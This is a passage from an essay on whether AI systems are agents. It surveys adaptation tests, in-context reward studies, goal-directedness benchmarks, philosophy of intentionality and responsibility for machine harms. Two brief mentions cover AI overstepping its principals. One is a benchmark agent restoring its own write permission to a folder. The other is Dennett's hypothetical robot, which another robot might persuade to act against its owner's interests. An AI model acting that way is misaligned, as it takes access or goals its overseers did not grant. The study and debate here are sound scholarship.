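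### Can a frozen model adapt within a conversation?

In ordinary use, a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also stay the same from one conversation to the next. But suppose a user warns a language-model agent that the commands for archiving and deleting files have been swapped on this computer. If the agent then uses "archive" to delete a file, it has changed its action because the action's effect changed, which the thermostat could not do.

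A language model with frozen weights can still pass the adaptation test if information about the effects of its actions changes what it does. A strict defender of the frozen-policy verdict will reply that only the input changed, and that one fixed function still maps the whole conversation to the next output. That objection would also disqualify the mouse, because Russell and Norvig's agent function maps an entire history to an action, and a single function of that kind could also describe a mouse that learns over forty trials. Kenton and colleagues identify the mouse's rule by what the mouse does after it has settled into the new conditions, and an experimenter can treat a language model in the same way.

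Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reward Is Enough* that a model adapted its responses to the scores they received. They gave the model a numerical score after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and their scores. The responses improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning was taking place inside the conversation.

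In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that see a record of their scored attempts improve because of the scores. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, they kept the record of attempts but reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out. A system that learned from reward should have done worse with reversed scores than with no record at all. Instead, the results stayed well above that baseline and close to those with true scores. In a further experiment with six models and a fixed record, true scores helped more than reversed or random ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the record helped, but reversed or random scores did at least as well, and in the other 213 the record didn't help. The models were largely imitating the attempts they saw. When one model could see its earlier attempts,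 the share of its programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%, and matches to the lowest-scoring attempts increased more than matches to the highest-scoring ones.

This is good evidence that models don't learn from bare scores, at least the small and medium-sized models Kwon and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about adaptation in general, because a score of 0.4, unlike some error messages, doesn't show why a program failed.

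Developers can also let an agent's weights keep changing during use. In 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* compared 14 ways for an agent to use experience from a series of related tasks. Some kept the experience in the conversation, and others also updated the weights. Adding one common reinforcement-learning method raised the average result under every way of managing the conversation. Kenton and colleagues' objection to frozen policies doesn't apply to an agent whose weights are updated this way.

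### Changing the world around a language-model agent

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to swapping the furnace for a cooling unit. The researchers took computer tasks that an agent had already solved, identified an assumption behind the solution, and changed the environment so that it no longer held. For example, a folder where the agent had saved its work might become read-only. The instructions and the standard for success stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change. The agent could still succeed, for instance by restoring its permission to write to the folder. The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven models solved at the first attempt, on the easiest and hardest of three collections.

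| Model | Easiest, original | Easiest, changed | Hardest, original | Hardest, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

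Singh and colleagues kept only task changes that made a known working solution fail, so a system that replayed a fixed routine would mostly have failed too. By that standard, the better agents adapted often, but doing well on the original tasks did not always mean doing well on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks in both collections and worse on the changed ones. GPT-5.5's lead should be read with some caution because the researchers also used it to design the changes and to check that the new tasks could be solved.

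The agents recovered a substantial part of the loss when they were told what had changed but not what to do about it. This is relevant to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which concerns what a system would do if it knew of the change. However, not knowing about the change was only part of the problem. Many agents came across evidence of it and failed to work out its cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and then give up.

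An experimenter can also change what success would bring. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each model did the same task under two prompts that differed only in the consequence of success, such as which nationality's lives it would save. Judges who could not see the consequence compared the results. If a model's preferences acted as incentives, it should have done better work when success would bring the outcome it preferred. The study reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. The models may have cared only about the task. They may also have been working as well as they could under both prompts, in which case even a real preference would not have changed the results.

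### Trying hard and keeping to a goal

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of random choices, and R_c the result it would get by fully using the abilities it shows on separate parts of the task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, the score is 0.5. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1.

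Each measurement of a block's height has a random error, so a model should measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. An instruction to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. The models may have been pursuing a competing goal, since developers often train them to keep answers short and finish promptly.

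Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the map, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. These changes resemble moving the cheese, but the model could see the new map each time, so one fixed rule, "head for the goal on the map", would work every time.

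A variation with a key comes closer to Kenton and colleagues' procedure. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key was no longer needed. A system that fetched the key only to reach the goal should have ignored it, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

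So the model mostly gave up a method that had stopped working, though an irrelevant object could distract it from its goal. Agency seems to require a system to adapt its methods while keeping its goal, and some tests focus on whether it keeps the goal. Lassiter and Bent describe one by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) that scores whether a system does so through ambiguous instructions and attempts to redirect it. The lowest level is for purely reactive systems, and the next is for systems that can restate a goal but are easy to divert from it.

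Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs meant to read information from a model's internal activity, to find out what the model represented. The best probe correctly identified up to 75.7% of the squares on a grid. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it recovered the walls poorly. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66.5% of the time afterward. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

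These recovered maps may explain some of the mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, as if the model had been heading for a goal it had slightly misplaced. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good on open floor. The real grid also fitted the model's behaviour over all moves better than the recovered map did, by about 87% to 82.5%.

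A probe can show that information is present in a model's internal activity without showing that the model uses it there. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in one layer at the places where the probes had read it, the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

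### Subjective, or relative like velocity?

The thermostat fails the adaptation test when considered alone but passes if its designers are counted as part of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgment about agency depends on choices like this, which they call a reference frame. Their conditions for agency are close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, causes its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires an arbitrary choice of reference point.

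The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. With a program, an observer can similarly draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.

Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the reading is correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, and the goal if the graph instead omits whether the reading is correct.

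McGregor and colleagues proved that every system fits some goal, so the observer needs a further principle to rule out trivial ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count as adaptation. An observer can count every change in a policy's output, or count none because the policy always gives the same output for the same input. The dispute over frozen language models was about which changes to count.

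Whether a system is an agent can depend on the frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Likewise, a homeowner and an engineer can agree that if the thermostat's actions had other effects, the installed device would not reverse its switching, but its designers would have built it differently. Once they specify whether the system includes the designers, they will also agree on whether it is an agent.

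The comparison with velocity is incomplete. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another by adding or subtracting the speed of the train. Abel and colleagues do not define a frame for agency mathematically, so there is no such general rule for agency yet, and they leave open how to choose a frame. But calling the choice "arbitrary" seems too strong, because the question being asked usually settles it. A homeowner who wants to know whether the old thermostat will work with a new cooling unit should leave the designers out of the frame, because they will not be there to rewire it.

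A system's goal is harder to identify objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that comes for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. There are always finer distinctions to draw. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. But two observers can check how well a stated model fits and agree on the result, so the measurement is relative to the model but not subjective. Putting out a different cheese would show whether the mouse wanted the first kind in particular. The observer still has to decide which distinctions are worth testing, based on what she needs to predict.

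## The origin test: whose goals does the system pursue?

Many people regard a machine, such as a thermostat, as a tool if its goal came from somebody else, no matter how well it pursues that goal or how quickly it adjusts when conditions change. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, adds that manufacturers and operators modify a system whenever it fails to serve their purposes, which is how people treat tools. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play checkers, held that any intentions a program seems to have are its programmer's.

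A derived goal is one that a system has only because a designer or user gave it that goal. On the origin test, a system is an agent only if it has some goals that are not derived. To apply the test, we need to know what would make a goal the system's own. Philosophers have mostly approached this through a parallel question about meaning.

### Original and derived intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A map of Panama is about Panama, and so is a belief that Panama has a canal. The philosopher John Searle held that the map has derived intentionality, since its lines stand for a coast only because people draw and read them that way. The belief, he held, has original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because it is about Panama whether or not anyone interprets it.

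Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, presents the case for this distinction before attacking it. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If someone puts its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, users may feel they are talking to somebody, but the program is still a tool, and its goal of answering correctly is derived. A chess computer has a less servile goal, since it tries to beat the person using it, and some of its internal states represent the board, but it still seems to be only our tool or toy. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

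His own example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size, weight and metal puts it into a state, Q, in which it accepts the coin. If a worthless metal slug also produces Q, the machine has made a mistake. He then imagines moving the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins came from American mints and match the quarter in everything the machine can detect. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine because it accepts these coins, the machine is now supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

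Searle could agree with all of this, because the machine is an artefact. He and Dennett disagree about people. Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that when someone looks out of the window and thinks she sees a horse, there is a fact about what she is thinking that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Dennett thinks that in this respect people are like the vending machine, only much more sophisticated.

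### Wired by an engineer or taught by experience

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about artefacts as they leave the factory, but he thought that learning could give an internal state a meaning of its own. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises his theory as three conditions that an output must meet to count as an action:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
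2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when the bird sees a red pellet. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and after a few repetitions the state triggers pecking. If the state had been correlated with gravel, pecking would have brought no reward and the state would not have come to trigger it. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the bird now pecks, and Dretske concludes that a thought, or at least a simple belief, governs its behaviour.

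The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates that the room is cold, and it causes an output. But an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because she knew what its bending indicated, and the thermostat itself learned nothing. Dretske took the same view of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Some internal state of the plant must track the season, but evolution linked that state to the colour.

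This theory leaves room for artificial agents. Dretske wrote to Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. He later argued that intelligence could not be artificial, because it has to be learned and whatever a system learns is not artificial. This may only mean that the engineer should not get credit for what the machine learned, which would be consistent with his earlier view.

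Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp end to the learning period. If the bird pecks at a red bead in its first week, it may have mistaken the bead for a pellet, or its inner state may still be coming to mean "small red thing". Dennett adds the case of a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske was willing to deny that unlearned behaviour involves beliefs. But trial and error over many generations shaped the cuckoo much as trial and error over a few days shaped the pecking bird, and it is hard to see why only the shorter process could give a state its meaning.

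### Natural selection as a designer

Dennett's main reply to the origin argument is a story about a robot. Someone who wants to see the 25th century arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. To protect and power the capsule, she builds a robot to carry it around. She will be asleep, so the robot must plan for itself. It must find fuel, recognise danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots, and some of its projects may last a century. It may even act against her interests if another robot persuades it to put a different mission first.

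According to the origin argument, this robot is still a tool, because all its goals derive from its purpose of keeping the sleeper alive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things in almost the same terms, as survival machines for their genes. People feel hunger and fear because those feelings helped their ancestors' genes spread. If the robot has no goals of its own because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then people have none either. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived "in just the same way" as that of our robots.

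One objection is that the sleeper has purposes and natural selection doesn't. Dennett acknowledges that genes are "selfish" only metaphorically, and that it seems odd for real goals to derive from metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection favours features for what they do, even though it has no foresight and represents nothing. It favoured hearts for pumping blood, not for the sound they make, and any biologist who says that eyes are for seeing has already accepted this kind of purpose.

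That may be enough to show that hearts have functions, but a critic can still object that an engineer made the robot, while on the evolutionary account no person made us. The critic could then say that the robot's goals belong to its engineer, and that ours belong to us because they could belong to nobody else.

This defence makes human agency depend too much on the absence of a designer. Many religious people believe that God made them for a purpose, and few of them conclude that they have no purposes of their own. If people could have agency despite being made for a purpose, we need a further argument to show that machines can't.

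So Dennett's reply refutes the claim that an outside origin is enough to make something a tool. It doesn't show that any particular machine has goals of its own, and the vending machine clearly has none. Searle can also avoid the reply, because he thought intentionality came from the causal powers of brains rather than from their history. But he must then say which powers those are and why no machine could have them.

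### What reinforcement learning adds

Even if origin alone doesn't decide the matter, learning might still mark an important difference. Butlin accepts Dretske's demand for learning but thinks his conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigns a probability to each category, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable. After training, pictures of pandas produce a pattern of internal activity that causes the output "panda". This meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

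AlexNet's outputs have no effect on which picture it receives next. In reinforcement learning they do, and a system has to learn to use that effect. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

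R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the number of points it has just scored, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less.

Suppose the player can either take a coin worth 1 point, after which there is nothing more to win, or climb a ladder to a prize worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the full error.

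- Taking the coin gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for the coin becomes 1.
- The first climb scores nothing and leads to a place with an estimate of zero, so the estimate for climbing stays at 0.
- Taking the prize at the top gives 10 + 0 − 0, so that estimate becomes 10.
- The second climb gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for climbing becomes 9.

From then on the program chooses the ladder over the coin because climbing has led to the prize. Climbing scores nothing in itself, and nobody programmed it to favor ladders.

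For Butlin, a system is an agent if it has learned to choose some of its outputs for their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. DQN meets this test, but a robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze does not, because the programmer worked out the route. Because Butlin looks at how a system came to produce its outputs, DQN still counts as an agent after its engineers stop training it, whereas it would not under the adaptation test.

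He accepts the odd consequence that two systems can behave identically when only one is an agent. Suppose someone records what DQN does in every situation and uses AlexNet's method to train a second network to copy it. DQN is an agent and its copy is not, although an opponent would have no reason to treat them differently. Their histories matter only if we ask why each one climbs the ladder. DQN climbs because that led to the prize, while the copy climbs because it was trained to do what DQN does.

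Butlin denies, for the same reason, that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent. In that kind of training, the model's guess about the next word doesn't affect what text it receives next. But if developers use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, such as letting a model try to repair a website and rewarding it when the site works, each command affects what the model sees next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence of commands. A language model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's condition as well as DQN does.

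*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further and argues that some of these systems act for reasons. DQN stores only an estimate that climbing is good. Other systems learn a model of their environment and search through it before they choose. The model records that climbing leads to the top and that the prize is there. If we ask Anscombe's question of why such a system climbed, something inside it corresponds to the answer. Unlike the two-square vacuum cleaner, it represents a fact that counts in favour of its action, given its goal.

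In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung considers this an advanced form of goal-directedness, but not yet action for reasons. When you reach for a cup, your brain also represents how your hand will move, but you can't inspect or reconsider those representations, and it would be strange to call them your reasons. On his account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. This standard is close to what philosophers usually mean by intentional action, but it may exclude most animals, and Dung leaves open whether something less demanding would also be enough.

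### Who sets the reward?

DQN's designers decided it should seek points. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can escape this kind of dependence. Suppose a system's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The system may choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function determines what counts as improvement. A higher-level process could select a new reward function, but that process would need a standard of its own. Adding randomness would only make the system less predictable.

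This looks like a more exact version of the origin argument. But Sripada holds that either a designer or "biology" must set the reward in advance, and he takes seriously the evidence that people are reinforcement learners too. If they are, his argument also applies to them. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, and he doesn't claim that people would stop being agents.

A fixed source of reward also leaves open many of the goals a system will acquire. In Sripada's example, a person comes to want the Detroit Lions to win at football because an inborn liking for athletic displays and for the company of their father and friends becomes attached to the team through experience. In this way, a machine could in principle acquire a goal that none of its designers had thought of.

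Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, put more weight on whether a system can revise its values. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically examine. The comparison is useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, since people who grew up under oppression may lack autonomy but are still agents. Formosa and colleagues deny current systems even the most basic agency, arguing that the systems' objectives are fixed in advance. They contrast these systems with a bacterium pursuing its own survival, although the bacterium did not choose its objective either.

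### Having something at stake

A better defense of the contrast with the bacterium is that the bacterium dies if it fails. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built their 2009 definition of agency around this idea, and *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains the definition's three conditions.

- Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium's chemical processes produce the membrane and the other parts that keep those processes going. With an artificial system, a designer decides where it begins and ends.
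- Interactional asymmetry means that the system is itself a source of its activity. A bacterium uses energy it has gathered to swim towards more glucose, and doesn't merely drift there.
- Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by norms that its own organisation generates. Swimming towards glucose is a success for the bacterium because it needs glucose to continue to exist, whatever an observer may want.

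The third condition explains why a tremor in Parkinson's disease is not an action. The patient is a distinct individual and the movement comes from within her body, but it isn't regulated in pursuit of a goal. Candle flames and hurricanes sustain themselves for a while by drawing on their surroundings, but a flame can do nothing to improve its situation when the wax runs low.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity didn't produce it and doesn't directly affect it. For example, a bad answer leaves its weights unchanged. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the origin and continuing source of its exchange with the user. They call the model an "interlocutor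 automaton" and "a library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own. They don't mean this dismissively, and they criticise sceptics who overlook what the models can do.

Running a model in a loop with tools weakens the objection about asymmetry, since the system can then work for hours without another prompt, but it does little to answer the other two objections. If a language-model agent had to earn the money to rent the computers it ran on, its continued existence would depend on what it did, as the bacterium's does. A defender of the biological test could still object that people had set up the arrangement and told the agent to keep going.

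Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of, so they reject the idea that agency requires biology. Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out machines in advance because of their origin or material. If it did, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a person would not count as an agent, which he finds implausible.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks agents must consist of living cells. But Barandiaran and his co-authors don't list being alive among their conditions, and Tomczyk argues that an artificial system could meet them without being biologically alive. The dispute is over which functions matter. A functionalist may accept a system that pursues goals flexibly, while the biological test also requires the system to maintain its own existence.

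Hunger strikers are a problem for that further requirement because they deliberately act against their own survival. A defender can reply that only a being that needs food could refuse it as a protest, or that people also live by social norms. These replies plausibly explain how purposes began, but they give no reason to think purposes can't begin in any other way.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung suggests that much of the disagreement comes from looking for a single property. He describes a system by a profile with five dimensions.

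- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different situations. At a higher level, the system also works out which action will bring about the outcome it values.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone's prompting and, at a higher level, to rely on what the system has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to change the world without a person in between.
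- Planning is the ability to choose actions for their later consequences.
- Intentionality, in Dung's sense, is the ability to act for reasons. (This differs from Searle's sense, in which a map has intentionality.)

ChatGPT without added tools lacks autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and it lacks efficacy, because it only produces text for someone else to act on. A program that plays video games has more autonomy but only a little efficacy, since it changes only a virtual world. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension. One system is more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. As a result, many pairs can't be ranked.

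The profile explains why giving a chat program control of a computer makes such a difference even if the model stays the same. It still keeps a line between agents and other things, because Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness at all is not an agent. He decides whether a system has minimal goals much as Dennett does, by asking whether ascribing them helps to predict or explain its behaviour. Origin also still matters a little, since he gives no credit for planning that a designer has hard-wired, even though he describes his account as neutral about where agency comes from.

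### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that systems such as ChatGPT are agents but denies that they understand anything. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (van Lier, 2023) quotes him as saying that we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". If he is right, a system can be an agent without having beliefs or a life to protect.

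Van Lier objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. In earlier work, Floridi and J. W. Sanders called a man named Jan an agent if he starts a change in his surroundings, and admitted that this definition doesn't distinguish Jan from an earthquake. The objection is not quite fair because, as Formosa and colleagues note, Floridi and Sanders also proposed three criteria, the last of which excludes earthquakes: an agent interacts with its environment, acts without constant outside direction, and changes its behaviour through experience.

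Her other objection, about intelligence, is that a language model writes something useful only when a person prompts it well and checks the result, so the real author is a partnership in which the human partner is intelligent. This describes a conversation with a chatbot better than a language-model agent, which can take many steps before anyone looks. Van Lier discusses a similar case, the "self-driving" laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. She leaves open whether this is real autonomy or automation at a higher level.

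The origin of a language-model agent's goal is often easy to see. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, point out that these systems store their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them. A user can find the instruction she typed and see that the goal is derived. But knowing where the goal came from doesn't help her much in predicting what the system will do with it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against assuming that language-model agents can sustain coherent goals as other agents do, because they inherit the unreliability of their underlying models. A system with a derived goal can also act quite independently. Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, define artificial agents as "advanced tools" that can work more or less independently of the people who delegated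 to them.

The table applies each test to three systems. The game program is DQN after training, and the language-model agent is one that its developers also trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

| Test | Thermostat | Trained game program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Acts on beliefs and desires (Davidson) | Not an agent | Not an agent, as it has no language | Disputed |
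| Prediction: a goal adds something to the description | Borderline for Orseau and colleagues, not an agent for Bennett | Agent | Agent |
| Adaptation: it would act differently if its actions had other effects | Not an agent without its designers | Not an agent once its policy is frozen | Often an agent, if it learns of the change |
| Its goals are not derived | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
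| Its inner states guide it because of what it learned (Dretske) | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
| It learned to act for later results (Butlin) | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
| It maintains itself and has something at stake | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Profile (Dung) | Minimal goal-directedness at most | Goals, some autonomy and planning, little efficacy | Goals, planning and more efficacy, but usually needs a person to start it |
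| Interacts, runs unaided and learns (Floridi and Sanders) | Not an agent, as it doesn't learn | Agent while it is learning | Agent for Floridi, though without intelligence |

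## Responsibility: when a system can be held to account, and how courts treat it

An agent that causes harm does not always have to answer for it. If a dog runs at a postman and bites him, the dog is the source of the injury, but its owner has to explain, apologise and pay. The dog is still an agent, even though it can do none of these things. Similarly, a game program or a language-model agent could count as an agent on several of the tests for goals without being able to answer for anything.

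Being responsible for a harm can mean deserving blame or owing compensation. Someone deserves blame if she did wrong and could have known and done better. She is liable if a court can make her pay, which doesn't always require blame. An employer may have to pay for an accident its driver caused, even if it chose and trained him carefully. Philosophers who write about machines mostly discuss blame and courts mostly decide liability, so they can reach different conclusions about the same accident without contradicting each other.

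### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders set out to describe machines as moral agents without first deciding whether they have minds. An observer first chooses a level of abstraction, the set of features to take into account. At that level, a system is an agent if it meets their three conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Autonomy here means only that the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and adaptability means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

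A spam filter can count as an agent to its user but not to its programmer. Incoming mail changes the filter's state, and the filter moves the mail. It deletes old junk every night without a prompt. When the user rescues a message from the junk folder, the filter stops discarding mail from that sender. The user sees only what happens to her mail, and at that level the filter meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency. A programmer who reads the code sees one fixed rule for updating a list of senders. At the level of the code, the rules never change, so the filter is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence. The dispute over whether a frozen language model adapts within a conversation has the same structure.

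They call an action moral if it can cause good or evil, and they call any agent capable of such actions a moral agent. A filter that discards a letter from a hospital would qualify. They consider the filter accountable because it is a source of the harm and people can properly correct, disconnect or delete it. They do not consider it responsible, because praise and blame require intentions, which are not among the three conditions. They compare such systems to a search-and-rescue dog, which plays a leading part in saving a life even though it experiences the search only as a game.

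Bernd Carsten Stahl quotes an earlier version of their argument, which calls autonomous agents "legitimate sources of im/moral actions". He also describes a more practical case for going further. If nobody can reduce a machine's actions to human ones, ascribing responsibility to the computer may be the only manageable solution. This would be manageable for the company that owned the computer, but the victim would get nothing, because a computer has no money and no reason to mind being blamed.

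Floridi and Sanders avoid that result by denying that their agents are responsible. Their distinction is useful after an accident, when engineers need to find and fix the source of the harm whether or not anybody was at fault. But calling that source "accountable" is misleading, because the word ordinarily describes someone who can be expected to explain her actions, which the spam filter cannot do.

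*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own method to argue against them, comparing the user's level with the designer's. It asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. If a table that the agent cannot modify controls its behaviour, the designer can see this and is fully responsible. The paper argues that she keeps a strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, because she chose to build an agent that could do so.

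### Moral entities and owned instruments

The philosopher Deborah Johnson takes a position between that of Floridi and Sanders and the view that computers are morally neutral. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she starts from the standard account of action. She grants that a computer has internal states that cause its outputs, and that these outputs can help or harm people. In her view, though, a computer lacks an intention to act, which she connects with human freedom.

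Johnson also distinguishes a computer from a rock that happens to fall on someone, because designers make the computer behave in a certain way for a purpose, and users use that behaviour for their own purposes. If a bank's program rejects loan applications from a poor district, an explanation of the harm has to include the designer who made postcode a factor, the bank that chose the program, and the program that applied the rule to thousands of people. Johnson calls computers moral entities because they contribute in this way.

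Her argument about freedom is the weaker one. She doesn't show that people have a kind of freedom no machine could have, and if her point is only that designers gave the machine its purposes, Dennett's robot is a good reply. But her point about the bank doesn't depend on freedom. Even if the program were an agent, blaming it alone would ignore two parties who could have prevented the harm.

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argues that people should not build robots to which they would have obligations. Bryson later regretted the title because of the history it calls up. She meant that robots should be servants that people own. Designers determine a robot's goals, directly or through the way it learns, so they also decide whether people will have obligations to it. Bryson argues that people have limited time and concern for others, and that giving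 some to machines leaves less for human beings. Owners could also use a robot's supposed personhood to escape responsibility for what it does. She recommends, for example, backing up a robot's memory so that nobody has to choose between saving the robot and saving a person from a fire.

This argument holds even if machines can be agents, which makes it stronger than one that depends on denying that they can. But it assumes that designers know which properties they are building in. Reinforcement learning can produce goals that nobody chose, and might also produce other unintended properties. If someone ignored Bryson's advice and built a machine with interests of its own, Bryson could fairly criticise the builder, but it would not follow that everyone else could treat the machine as an instrument. Aristotle made a similar mistake when he inferred what slaves were from how their masters used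 them.

### What corporations have in common with machines

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), points out that people already hold some non-human agents responsible, namely corporations. One reason for doing so comes from his earlier work with Philip Pettit on how groups reach decisions. Suppose a company will sell a product only if it is both safe and legal, and its three directors disagree:

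| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

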